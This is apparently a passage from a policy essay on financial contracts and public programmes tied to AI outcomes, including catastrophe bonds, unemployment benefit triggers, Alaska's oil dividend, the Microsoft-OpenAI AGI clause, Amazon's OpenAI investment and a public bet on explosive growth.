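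The pandemic bonds had a measurable trigger but still paid out slowly, so a numerical trigger alone does not ensure a fast payout. A storm's pressure is known within hours and is closely related to the damage it can do. Counts of cases and deaths in an epidemic arrive late, depend on testing, and mostly measure harm that has already happened.

### Which of these an AI catastrophe would resemble

A blackout caused by an AI system might resemble a hurricane in how easily the damage can be measured. Grid operators know how many customers have lost power and for how long, so a contract could pay if, say, 5 million homes had no electricity for 48 hours. A pathogen designed with AI's help would resemble Covid-19. Doctors would count cases for weeks before anyone knew how far the disease would spread, and a contract with a cautious trigger would pay too late to contain it.

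Drafters would also have to decide whether to cover only harm caused by AI. Payouts from Jamaica's bond don't depend on what caused a storm, and a contract based on the number of homes without power could pay without establishing what caused the outage. A contract limited to AI-caused harm would first need an investigation, which could fail to find the cause. Scientists and governments were still arguing about the origin of Covid-19 years after it began. Paying regardless of cause is faster, but investors then have to cover ordinary blackouts and natural epidemics too, and they will charge for that.

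Hurricane bonds seldom lose money at the same time as shares, but the pandemic bonds did in 2020, when US share prices fell by about a third between mid-February and late March. An AI catastrophe could also cause losses on shares and on the bonds covering it at the same time, and the shares of AI companies, which many pension funds own, could fall the most.

Investors charge more to cover losses that arrive together. With the risk aversion of 4 that Chen uses for households, losing a dollar after a 30% fall in wealth is about 4.2 times as bad as losing one in a normal year. An investor who would accept a spread of 1.5% on a hurricane bond with an expected loss of 1.5% would want about 6.2% on an AI bond with the same expected loss. Investors charged 7% for Jamaica's hurricane risk even though that risk had little to do with share prices, so the AI bond would cost considerably more. Cover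 for a smaller, regional AI disaster would avoid most of this extra cost, which is another reason to expect cover for limited disasters first.

### Which an investment bust would resemble

In an AI investment bust, banks could lose money before their reported capital ratios fell. Suppose the bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets has lent $20 billion to data centres, and the bust cuts the value of those loans by 40%. The economic loss of $8 billion would take its capital ratio from 7% to 3%. But if most borrowers are still making payments, the bank may not have to report most of that loss for several quarters. Depositors who can estimate the loss themselves will withdraw their money sooner, so the capital trigger would come too late and the regulator would face the same choice as FINMA.

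Losses on contingent convertibles also spread to similar bonds more readily than losses on catastrophe bonds do. Hurricane Melissa gave investors no reason to think worse of a bond on Japanese earthquakes. But when Credit Suisse's bonds were written off, investors sold similar bonds from other banks, partly because they doubted the rules and partly because they feared that other banks were weak. In an AI bust the second fear would often be justified, because many banks could have lent to the same companies. Write-offs would also hit funds that might already have lost money on AI shares, and banks would find it expensive to replace the bonds just when they needed capital.

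Conversion would help bondholders less than it seems, because they would receive bank shares in the middle of a slump and might have to sell them at once if their own rules forbid them to hold shares. Conversion would still split the loss more fairly than a write-off. It would also give existing shareholders a reason to stop a bank from lending too much to data centres, since conversion shrinks their stake.

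Regulators could make the bonds more reliable before a bust by publishing how they would treat emergency loans and whether shareholders must lose everything first. British and EU law already covers shareholder losses for banks there. Investors can price a harsh rule if they know it in advance, as buyers of Jamaica's bonds do. The write-off would spare depositors and taxpayers some of the loss, but a builder whose data-centre contract had fallen through would still receive nothing.

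## How long indexed transfers and automatic rules last

That builder would more likely get help from a public programme, such as unemployment benefits that last longer when many people are out of work. Legislatures have kept to some of these indexed transfers much more faithfully than to others. Social Security pensions in the United States have risen with prices since the 1970s. A 1970 law that extends unemployment benefits automatically is still in force, though it has provided little money in most recessions. Alaska's oil dividend followed a formula for more than thirty years, until 2016, when a governor vetoed half of the payment.

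### Social Security and prices

The Social Security Act ties the yearly increase in benefits to an index of the prices that urban wage earners and clerical workers pay. The increase for 2027 is 3.6%, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026). It adds about $75 a month to the average retirement pension and reaches 76 million people, including recipients of a related benefit for poor elderly and disabled people. The agency's *Social Security Announces 2.8 Percent Benefit Increase for 2026* (2025) lists increases of 2.8% for 2026 and 2.5% for 2025, and an average of about 3.1% over the preceding decade.

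Congress does not vote on these increases. If it did, and failed to agree for ten years while prices rose 3.1% a year, a $2,000 monthly pension would then buy what $1,470 buys today. The increases are also fairly easy to afford, because inflation usually raises wages and therefore the payroll taxes that finance pensions.

Indexing pensions to prices protects retirees against inflation but gives them no share of an AI boom. If output rose by half while prices stayed flat, their pensions would not change. Linking pensions to output would give retirees part of the gain, but it would expose the government to the same revenue risk as GDP-linked debt.

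### Extended Benefits and the look-back

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Congress passed temporary laws to add more weeks in 1958 and 1961, and in 1970 it created a permanent programme, Extended Benefits, to add them automatically. *Background Paper on Extended Benefits* (2001), by the National Employment Law Project, a group that campaigns for workers, explains that the programme was meant to avoid the delays and disputes of the temporary laws. The federal government and the states normally split the programme's cost equally.

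The Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014) describes the triggers for extended unemployment benefits. Every state must use a trigger based on the insured unemployment rate, which is the ratio of people claiming regular benefits to jobs covered by the insurance. This rate must be at least 5% over 13 weeks and at least 120% of its average for the same weeks in the previous two years. States may add a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which also counts jobseekers who receive no benefits. This optional trigger provides 13 extra weeks of benefits when the rate is at least 6.5% and 20 when it is at least 8%, if the rate is also at least 110% of its level in either of the previous two years.

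The comparison with earlier years, called a look-back, limits the extra weeks to periods when unemployment has recently risen. If a state's total unemployment rate has been 5% for years, then jumps to 10% and stays there, the extra weeks eventually end.

| Year after the jump | Unemployment rate | Rate needed, two-year look-back | Rate needed, three-year look-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
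| 2 | 10% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 11% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 11% | 11% |

With the two-year look-back, the extra weeks of unemployment benefits stop in the third year even if jobs are still as scarce. They stopped in Ohio in May 1983, when the state's unemployment rate was 12.9%, and in Michigan a month later, when the rate there was 14.6%. Louisiana lost its extra weeks during the oil slump of 1987, with unemployment at 12.7%. A federal advisory council later found that the look-back gave the hardest-hit states the shortest periods of extra benefits, and in 1994 it recommended a trigger without a look-back.

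A lasting loss of jobs to AI could follow the pattern in the table. The look-back suits a recession, in which unemployment rises and then falls. If AI raised unemployment permanently, the extra weeks of benefits would end just as it became clear that the old jobs were not coming back.

The main trigger has also become harder to reach. In 1981 Congress abolished a national trigger that had added weeks of benefits in every state when the national insured rate reached 4.5%, and raised the state thresholds by one percentage point. Meanwhile, the share of unemployed people who received benefits declined. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese report in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* that only 28% of unemployed Americans received regular benefits in 2018. In 2000 New Hampshire had a total unemployment rate of 2.5% but an insured rate of only 0.5%. At that ratio, the state would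 have needed total unemployment of about 25% to reach the 5% threshold.

Congress had to repair the Extended Benefits programme during the Great Recession, which began in December 2007. *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (Congdon and Vroman 2021) describes the changes. In 2009 the federal government took over nearly all the cost, which encouraged 26 states and the District of Columbia to add the total unemployment trigger. Only 12 states had used it before. According to one study the paper cites, states that made this change accounted for more than two-thirds of all first payments of Extended Benefits between 2008 and 2012. A law passed in 2010 also let states look back three years instead of two. The extra federal funding and the longer look-back both expired at the end of 2013.

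Even with the repairs, Extended Benefits paid only $29.5 billion between 2008 and 2013. A separate emergency programme that Congress created in 2008 paid $230 billion. The 1970 law has lasted more than half a century, but Congress has rarely relied on it alone.

### Emergency laws compared with automatic triggers

Emergency unemployment programmes depend on repeated votes. Congress extended the 2008 programme in 11 laws, but the programme still lapsed three times in 2010, once for seven weeks. States could pay the missing weeks later, but many claimants had stopped filing and had to apply again. For workers receiving $300 a week, the longest gap delayed $2,100 that they might have needed for rent. Emergency laws also tend to come late. The 1991 programme began eight months after that recession ended, and the 2008 programme began seven months after the Great Recession started.

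Despite these delays, Congress performed better than many economists would expect. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, simulated the working lives of a large group of people, using official data on how often Americans find and lose jobs. They then compared what Congress did between 2001 and 2015 with 18 automatic designs, which differed in three respects:

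- Some designs added 26 or 52 weeks nationwide at the first sign of a recession, when the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months.
- The simplest designs added 26 weeks once a state's unemployment rate passed 6.5%. Others had up to four thresholds, with as many as 52 extra weeks at 8.5%.
- When unemployment fell below a threshold, some designs stopped the extra weeks at once, while others let people finish the weeks they had been promised.

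Congress's emergency laws covered about as many of the long-term unemployed as the more generous designs and, on average, paid out when jobs were scarcer. Designs that responded to early signs of recession sometimes paid while unemployment was still very low. Early triggers based on a single state's unemployment rate often gave false alarms, partly because state estimates are unreliable when first published.

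The comparison covers only two recessions, and averages don't show the gaps between one law's expiry and the next law's passage. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues count seven lapses in emergency benefits between 2002 and 2012, and another at the start of 2021. In January 2014 the maximum number of extra weeks of benefits fell from 67 to none. The researchers warn that Congress may not act as well in future, and an AI slump would give its members new reasons to disagree. Some might argue that displaced workers needed retraining rather than longer benefits, or that the unemployment had nothing to do with AI.

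The simulations also suggest that automatic extensions would cost almost nothing extra, because Congress ends up spending similar sums anyway. But the Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of proposed laws relative to existing law, which includes no future emergency programmes. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a recession in which Congress would spend $200 billion on extra weeks. An automatic rule that spent the same amount would have an expected cost of $20 billion a year, and the official estimate would count most or all of that as new spending. This makes it hard to pass an automatic rule before a crisis, when the odds of needing one still seem low.

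Automatic programmes already provide much of the help in a recession. Unemployment benefit payments rose by $98 billion between 2007 and 2009. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese calculate that at least $64 billion of the increase would have happened without any new law, including $47 billion through the regular programme. Extra weeks of benefits matter little early in a recession because few people have been out of work for 26 weeks. Even at the peak of a simulated recession like that of 2007–09, two-thirds of the unemployed had been out of work for less time than that. If AI eliminated whole occupations, more people would reach the 26-week limit, and the extra weeks would be worth more to them.

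Economists disagree about the multiplier for unemployment benefits, which is the extra output from each extra dollar of spending. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese think that raising benefits for the short-term unemployed probably has a multiplier between 0.5 and 1 when the central bank cannot cut interest rates much further, but they cannot rule out values from 0 to 2. The economist Mark Zandi estimated 1.64 for extending benefits, and a 1999 study for the Department of Labor estimated 2.15 for unemployment benefits generally. The case for automatic benefits as income support is therefore stronger than the case for them as stimulus.

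Longer benefits can also create moral hazard by making people slower to take a new job. Congdon and Vroman review several studies of the Great Recession and conclude that the effect on unemployment was small. One, by Jesse Rothstein, estimates that the extensions raised the unemployment rate by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points in January 2011, when it was about 9%. Most of that increase came from people who kept looking for work instead of giving up. Errors in the first estimates of state unemployment gave some states longer benefits than the corrected data would have justified. A second study uses these errors to measure the effect of longer benefits, and finds that extending them from 26 to 99 weeks raised unemployment by 0.3 percentage points at most.

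Extending unemployment benefits may raise unemployment more when benefits are short to begin with. Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, compare states that chose different Extended Benefits triggers over five decades. They find that extensions had minimal effects when benefits were already long, as in the Great Recession, but substantially raised unemployment when benefits were short. Several states now offer fewer than 26 weeks of regular benefits, so the first weeks added in response to job losses from AI might raise unemployment more than studies of 2008–13 suggest, though they would also help people with the least protection.

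### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The government can invest the principal but cannot spend it without another amendment. It can spend the investment income, part of which funds the dividend under a 1982 law.

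The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the formula for the state's Permanent Fund dividend. The state takes 21% of the fund's net income over the last five years, transfers half of that to a dividend account, and divides the transfer by the number of eligible residents. If the fund earned $15 billion over five years, 21% would be $3.15 billion and half of that $1.575 billion, so each of 630,000 recipients would get $2,500. Because the formula uses five years of income, one bad year in the markets does not eliminate the payment.

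Every year from 1982, the legislature approved the transfer in its budget, partly because nobody was sure the constitution allowed an automatic one. In 2016 it approved an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker, facing a budget shortfall after oil prices fell, cut this to $695.65 million, and each resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to set aside the fund's income for dividends permanently, so the transfer needed no yearly approval and the governor could not veto it. The court ruled against them in August 2017. Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, and the judges held that the 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund but not the use of the fund's income. The dividend formula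 remains in the statute, but the legislature can approve less than the formula provides, and the governor can veto part of what it approves.

The cut that began in a fiscal emergency has become normal. Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017) reports that residents received $1,100 in 2017, instead of the more than $2,300 the formula would have given them. Payments have since varied with each year's budget negotiations. They reached $3,284 in 2022, including $650 of energy relief, and fell to $1,312 the next year, according to the Juneau Empire.

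| Year | Payment under the formula | Dividend paid | Share of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2,000 | $1,022 | 51% |
| 2017 | More than $2,300 | $1,100 | Less than 48% |
| 2025 | About $3,800 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | About $3,800 | $1,000, plus $200 of energy relief | 26%, or 32% with the relief |

Sabbatini reported in the Juneau Independent that Alaska's 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which would be worth about $3,300 now. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) confirms that the latest payment was $1,200.

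The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) records that year's dividend shrinking from the $2.37 billion Governor Mike Dunleavy requested to $992 million in the House's vote and $674 million in the final budget. A full dividend would have required a large withdrawal from state savings, which three-quarters of lawmakers must approve. Calvin Schrage, a House leader, objected that budgeting for one without the votes to fund it would give people false hope, according to the Juneau Independent.

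Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax. A yearly withdrawal from the Permanent Fund now supplies more than 60% of its general budget, and oil revenue about 30% (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). Dividends therefore compete with schools and other public services for the fund's income. The gap between Dunleavy's request and the final amount was about $1.7 billion, nearly eleven times the one-off increase in school funding that the House proposed.

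A fund that invested in AI companies and paid citizens a dividend could face the same conflict. If a falling labour share left the government short of tax revenue, the fund would be an obvious source of money for hospitals and schools, which would put the dividend at risk when workers needed it most.

### Why some rules last and others don't

Of the three programmes, only Social Security fits the common explanation that rules raising payments outlast rules cutting them because voters notice a loss. Alaska's formula would have raised payments, but legislators overrode it. The look-back cuts payments, yet Congress suspended its two-year version for only about three years and then let it return. A look-back may last because it takes benefits from a small group unlikely to vote together, and no politician has to propose a cut. A formula that openly lowered 76 million pensions would be a much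 harder test of whether automatic cuts can last.

The number of recipients also explains less about how long a transfer lasts than it seems to. More than 600,000 Alaskans receive the dividend, so a governor who halves it disappoints a large part of the electorate. The 2016 veto cost a family of four about $4,000. But the same families use the schools that the money helps pay for, and many would object to an income tax. Retirees on Social Security have a clearer common interest, and their pensions have a dedicated source of revenue in the payroll tax.

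Setting money aside protects it only as far as the law limits how the government can spend it. Alaska's constitution has protected the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but not the income, which now pays for most of the state's general budget. An earmarked fund can also go unused. In 2001 the federal account for Extended Benefits held $17 billion, but the thresholds for using it were so high that most states could not have drawn on it unless a recession became severe.

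Yearly approval better explains Alaska's experience, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the legislature approved the transfer and followed the formula every year for more than three decades. The weakness of relying on yearly approval became visible only when oil revenue fell. Emergency unemployment benefits also continue only while Congress keeps voting for them. Social Security increases take effect unless Congress passes a law to stop them, so a deadlock leaves pensions rising but can end emergency benefits.

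Recipients usually cannot sue to keep a formula in place. Argentina's warrant holders could sue under a contract, but the Alaskans who sued in 2016 had only a statute, which the constitution overrode. An AI transfer would be safer if the law authorised payments permanently and funded them from a tax whose revenue rises in the same conditions as the payments. For a transfer that starts when the labour share falls, a tax on capital income would fit better than a tax on wages.

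Permanent rules also have a drawback. The delegates who wrote Alaska's constitution considered earmarked revenue "a fiscal evil" because it took control of spending away from elected officials. This objection is stronger under deep uncertainty, when a rule may turn out to be badly designed. For example, if AI pushed people out of the labour force without raising the unemployment rate, lawmakers would want to quickly replace a trigger based on that rate.

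A legislature could keep that control by reviewing the trigger every few years, with payments continuing under the old rule until it agreed on a new one. The three-year look-back, by contrast, was set to expire at the end of 2013 unless Congress renewed it. Congress did not, and states went back to the two-year look-back, which had already failed in Ohio and Michigan.

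## Contracts already tied to AI outcomes

Companies can replace a bad trigger in a contract faster than legislatures can replace one in a law. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped a clause, which had never taken effect, that made Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI also has agreements with Amazon and with its own nonprofit parent in which payments depend on how well OpenAI does. Five people have also bet on whether the US economy will grow explosively.

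### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system might do most office work better than the average clerk but be unable to lay bricks or nurse a patient. Whether it qualifies depends on whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn, and on whether the humans in the comparison are average workers or experts. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared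 an early declaration (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, and OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration because it would end Microsoft's rights.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft included a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This protected Microsoft against an early declaration, since a dollar figure is harder to interpret loosely than the definition in OpenAI's charter. But judging whether a system could generate those profits requires a forecast, so the companies could still have disagreed. The test also had a large basis risk, because competition might push prices so low that a system better than people at nearly everything earned little, while a popular product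 with advertising might earn $100 billion without being AGI.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. They also reduced the consequences of a declaration by letting Microsoft keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. According to OpenAI (2025), verification would still end the exclusivity of that licence, Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models), and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep through 2030.

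| Version | Who would decide that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, applying a test of about $100 billion in profit | Commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify | Exclusive rights, revenue share and research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

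A panel guards against a self-interested declaration, but its members would still have needed a definition. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, it remained unclear how the panel would work and which definition it would use. Credit Suisse's bondholders went to court over a regulator's judgment even though the contract described the event. Microsoft and OpenAI could have disputed both the panel's judgment and the definition.

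The October agreement also sets limits based on computing power. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, Microsoft's models would be subject to computing thresholds well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time of the agreement. Engineers can measure computing power, which leaves less to argue about. But it is only a proxy for AGI, since a more efficient training method could produce AGI below the thresholds.

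### Why a date replaced the trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Two months later they replaced that process with fixed dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would pay it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Directions on Microsoft (2026) and Willison both take the wording to mean that the AGI clause is gone.

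Transformer puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at roughly 20%, so if OpenAI earned $50 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, Microsoft would be due $10 billion a year. If a panel verified AGI in January 2028 and so ended the payments, Microsoft would lose $30 billion. With that much depending on one decision, each company would have reason to hire experts, challenge the panel's members and time its announcements to suit its case, none of which would affect a fixed cutoff at the end of 2030.

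If both companies put the chance of verification by January 2028 at 50%, the expected payment to Microsoft would be $15 billion, and both might prefer to fix the payment at that amount. But suppose OpenAI thinks the chance is 70% and Microsoft thinks it is 30%. OpenAI then expects to pay $9 billion and Microsoft expects to receive $21 billion, so no fixed sum suits both. This kind of disagreement makes a trigger hard to remove, though it also makes one easy to add, as when it helped governments and their creditors agree on GDP warrants.

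Microsoft and OpenAI may have reached agreement because they were bargaining over much more than AGI. OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider, which it needed for a deal with Amazon, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The companies said greater predictability was one of their aims. They did not publish the size of the cap, so outsiders can't calculate what each side gave up.

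Microsoft's income from the contract still depends on how AI develops, because the payments rise with OpenAI's revenue until they reach a cap. Accountants can check revenue, whereas a panel would have had to decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The cap limits what OpenAI owes if its revenue grows very large, and Microsoft would then gain mainly through its stake in the company, which was about 27% in October 2025.

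### Amazon's $35 billion

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It was to pay $15 billion at the end of March and the other $35 billion under a separate agreement, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it liked. Two events would oblige it to buy them all:

- OpenAI gave notice that it planned to list its shares. Amazon then had four weeks, or five business days from the public filing of OpenAI's prospectus if that came later.
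- OpenAI reached a "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon then had five business days from receiving notice.

Amazon blacked out the definition of the second event in the public copy, and its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes the event only as "specified milestones". The contract can work between the two companies because they know the terms, but OpenAI's lenders and Amazon's shareholders cannot tell which outcomes would trigger a $35 billion payment.

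Before the agreement was public, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that Amazon's investment might depend on a listing or on AGI. Neither company has confirmed an AGI trigger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", according to GeekWire. That rules out a clause like Microsoft's, under which AGI would have ended payments, but taken literally it still allows a clause under which AGI would trigger a payment.

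The price was the same whatever the trigger, about $687.69 a share (the commitment divided by the number of shares). If OpenAI had listed at half that price, Amazon would have had to pay $35 billion for shares worth $17.5 billion. OpenAI might not have benefited from this insurance, though, because a company whose value has halved is likely to postpone its listing. Amazon's obligation also depended on OpenAI not being bankrupt or in the process of being sold, on regulatory approvals, and on other conditions that Amazon redacted.

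The agreement would therefore have delivered money most reliably when OpenAI was doing well. It did even less to hedge Amazon. OpenAI had agreed to spend another $100 billion over eight years with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. In an AI investment bust, Amazon could have lost money on the shares and lost the customer.

The commitment was due to end on 31 December 2028, or earlier if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ended. If either company broke its promise, the other could ask a court to enforce it. Damages could not exceed the part of the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid, except in cases of deliberate fraud or wilful misconduct. If Amazon had paid $13.7 billion and then refused to continue, OpenAI could have claimed at most $21.3 billion, with nothing for lost profits. Amazon guaranteed the obligations of the subsidiary that made the investment,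 which reduced OpenAI's counterparty risk.

Amazon paid early, investing $13.7 billion between April and June 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) reports that Amazon now owns about 5% of OpenAI. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon gave no reason for paying early. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* (Zhang Yaqi, 张雅琦) summarises a Financial Times report that neither trigger had been met, and that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft.

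Outsiders can't check the hidden milestone directly, but the two instalments support that account, since a trigger would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once. This evidence is not conclusive, because the agreement allowed a partial purchase if the law permitted Amazon to buy only some of the shares.

An investor that can wait until 2028 and still pay the February price normally has reason to wait, since the shares might fall. Amazon gave up that protection by paying before the latest date set by the triggers, probably because it wanted a strong OpenAI soon as a customer for its cloud and chips.

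### From a profit cap to a warrant

OpenAI's early investors had accepted a limit on how much they could earn from AGI. According to Transformer, any profit above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit. If an investor with a $10 million holding had been due $3 billion in profits, the investor would have received $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $2 billion. This was a state-contingent contract that would have paid a charity in an extreme boom, and it did not need a definition of AGI.

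OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth around $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI does extremely well.

The OpenAI Foundation holds a warrant that will give it "significant additional equity" if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. A tenfold rise over 15 years is growth of 16.6% a year. The Foundation's stake implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the start, so it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

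OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would receive. Its description also does not specify whether the share price must be above the threshold on the fifteenth anniversary or could pass it later, or whether one day's price is enough. If the threshold is not adjusted for inflation, inflation will account for part of the required rise. At 3% annual inflation, a tenfold rise over 15 years is only a 6.4-fold rise in real value.

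Taylor (2025) announced the reorganisation in *Built to benefit everyone* and wrote that the extra shares depended on a "valuation milestone", which is slightly different from a share-price test. If OpenAI sold $500 billion of new shares at an unchanged price, its valuation would double but its share price would not move. The legal text presumably specifies which test applies.

Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit gave up most of its claim on OpenAI's future profits for far too little. But its new shares already have value, whereas under the old cap it would have received nothing until investors had received enormous returns. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI risks. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely extreme profits were, and on the size of a warrant that outsiders can't value.

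OpenAI's removal of the profit cap also affected the reported definition of AGI in its contract with Microsoft, because that definition relied on the maximum profits due to early investors and there was no longer a maximum. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies described the definition as unchanged, but they did not explain how the test would work without a maximum.

Investors set the share price, so a warrant that depends on it avoids the arguments about statistics that followed Argentina's GDP warrants. OpenAI can also pay by issuing new shares, which takes no cash and spreads the cost across the other shareholders. But the payout jumps at a single threshold, which creates moral hazard. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can block the release of a model on safety grounds. If the price stood at 9.8 times its starting level shortly before the test, the Foundation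 would have a financial reason not to block a model of doubtful safety. The public would gain only through the Foundation's spending, and only if OpenAI itself prospered. If a competitor captured the profits of an AI boom, the warrant would pay nothing.

### The growth bet

The August 2026 bet has fuller published terms than any of these corporate contracts. It began with an exchange on X between the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total on fast growth, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per head in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier.

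The drafters anticipated several of the problems that have caused trouble in other contracts.

| Clause in the bet | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Names one BEA series, which covers output per head | A dispute over which growth figure counts | Errors in measuring AI prices |
| Measures growth from the previous peak | Payment for a recovery from a slump | Years of growth just below 15% |
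| Counts only human beings as population | A change in the figures if statisticians start counting AI systems as people | A rise in output per head because many people have died |
| Settles on the first clear result and uses BEA's third estimate for close calls | A new dispute after each revision | Payment on a figure that BEA later corrects |
| Leaves unclear results to a neutral arbiter | Deadlock if BEA abandons the series | A dispute over who the arbiter should be |
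| Adjusts the stakes for consumer prices | Inflation that erodes the winnings | A payout that means little to winners who are already rich |
| Requires no escrow | Money tied up for more than seven years | A loser who cannot or will not pay |

The previous-peak rule fixes the weakness in Ukraine's warrants. If output per head fell from 100 to 85 and then returned to 100, it would have grown by 17.6%, but the bet would not pay. The 15% threshold is still all-or-nothing. If output per head grew by 14% every year from 2027 to 2033, it would end up two and a half times as high, but those who bet against fast growth would win. To protect people from a boom, a contract would need payments that rose gradually with growth.

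Without the human-only clause, a decision to count 100 million AI systems as residents could cut measured output per head by more than a fifth. The clause doesn't cover a fall in the human population. If a pandemic killed one person in five and output fell by only 5%, output per head would rise by almost 19% and the fast-growth side would collect. Output per head also doesn't measure how the gains are shared, so a bet of this kind would pay out whether or not wages kept up.

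The bet's rules on revisions favour the fast-growth side. If BEA's first estimate shows growth of 16%, that side wins at once, even if BEA later lowers the figure to 13%. If the first estimate is 13% and BEA raises it to 16% before the bet ends, the fast-growth side wins at that point. The special rule for close calls applies only between 14.5% and 15.5%. That band is probably wide enough for ordinary revisions, but an economy growing at 15% a year would be much harder to measure than today's.

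*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* describes the parties' promise as an honour commitment backed by reputation. The parties are publicly named, so refusing to pay would be embarrassing, and the sums are small enough for that embarrassment to matter. Ho would owe $200,000 of the $240,000 that the fast-growth side could win, so Albanie and Cohen both depend on one person. The terms do not cover a party's death or bankruptcy. Reputation would be much weaker security for a contract worth billions, as holders of Argentina's warrants found.

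The 4-to-1 odds imply a 20% chance of fast growth. People who bet for profit should think the chance is higher than that if they back fast growth and lower if they bet against it. None of the bettors appears to be protecting an income that AI threatens.

If MacAskill wins his part of the bet, Moll will give $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. The charity would receive the money while AI was changing the economy very quickly, when such work might be most needed. But output per head would already have jumped by 15%, and it might be too late for some of the work the money was meant to support.

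## Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds and profit-sharing clauses

Amazon's commitment and the growth bet move money only between parties who chose to sign. Some proposals would have AI companies arrange money in advance for other people whom an AI disaster might hurt or an AI boom might leave behind. The companies would do this through catastrophe bonds that pay after a disaster or clauses that share out extreme profits.

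### A bond that the developer sponsors

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an article in the online AI policy magazine AI Frontiers, suggests that the companies developing the most advanced models sponsor catastrophe bonds themselves. Ordinary insurers have no long record of AI losses to set prices from, and one disaster could cost more than any of them could pay.

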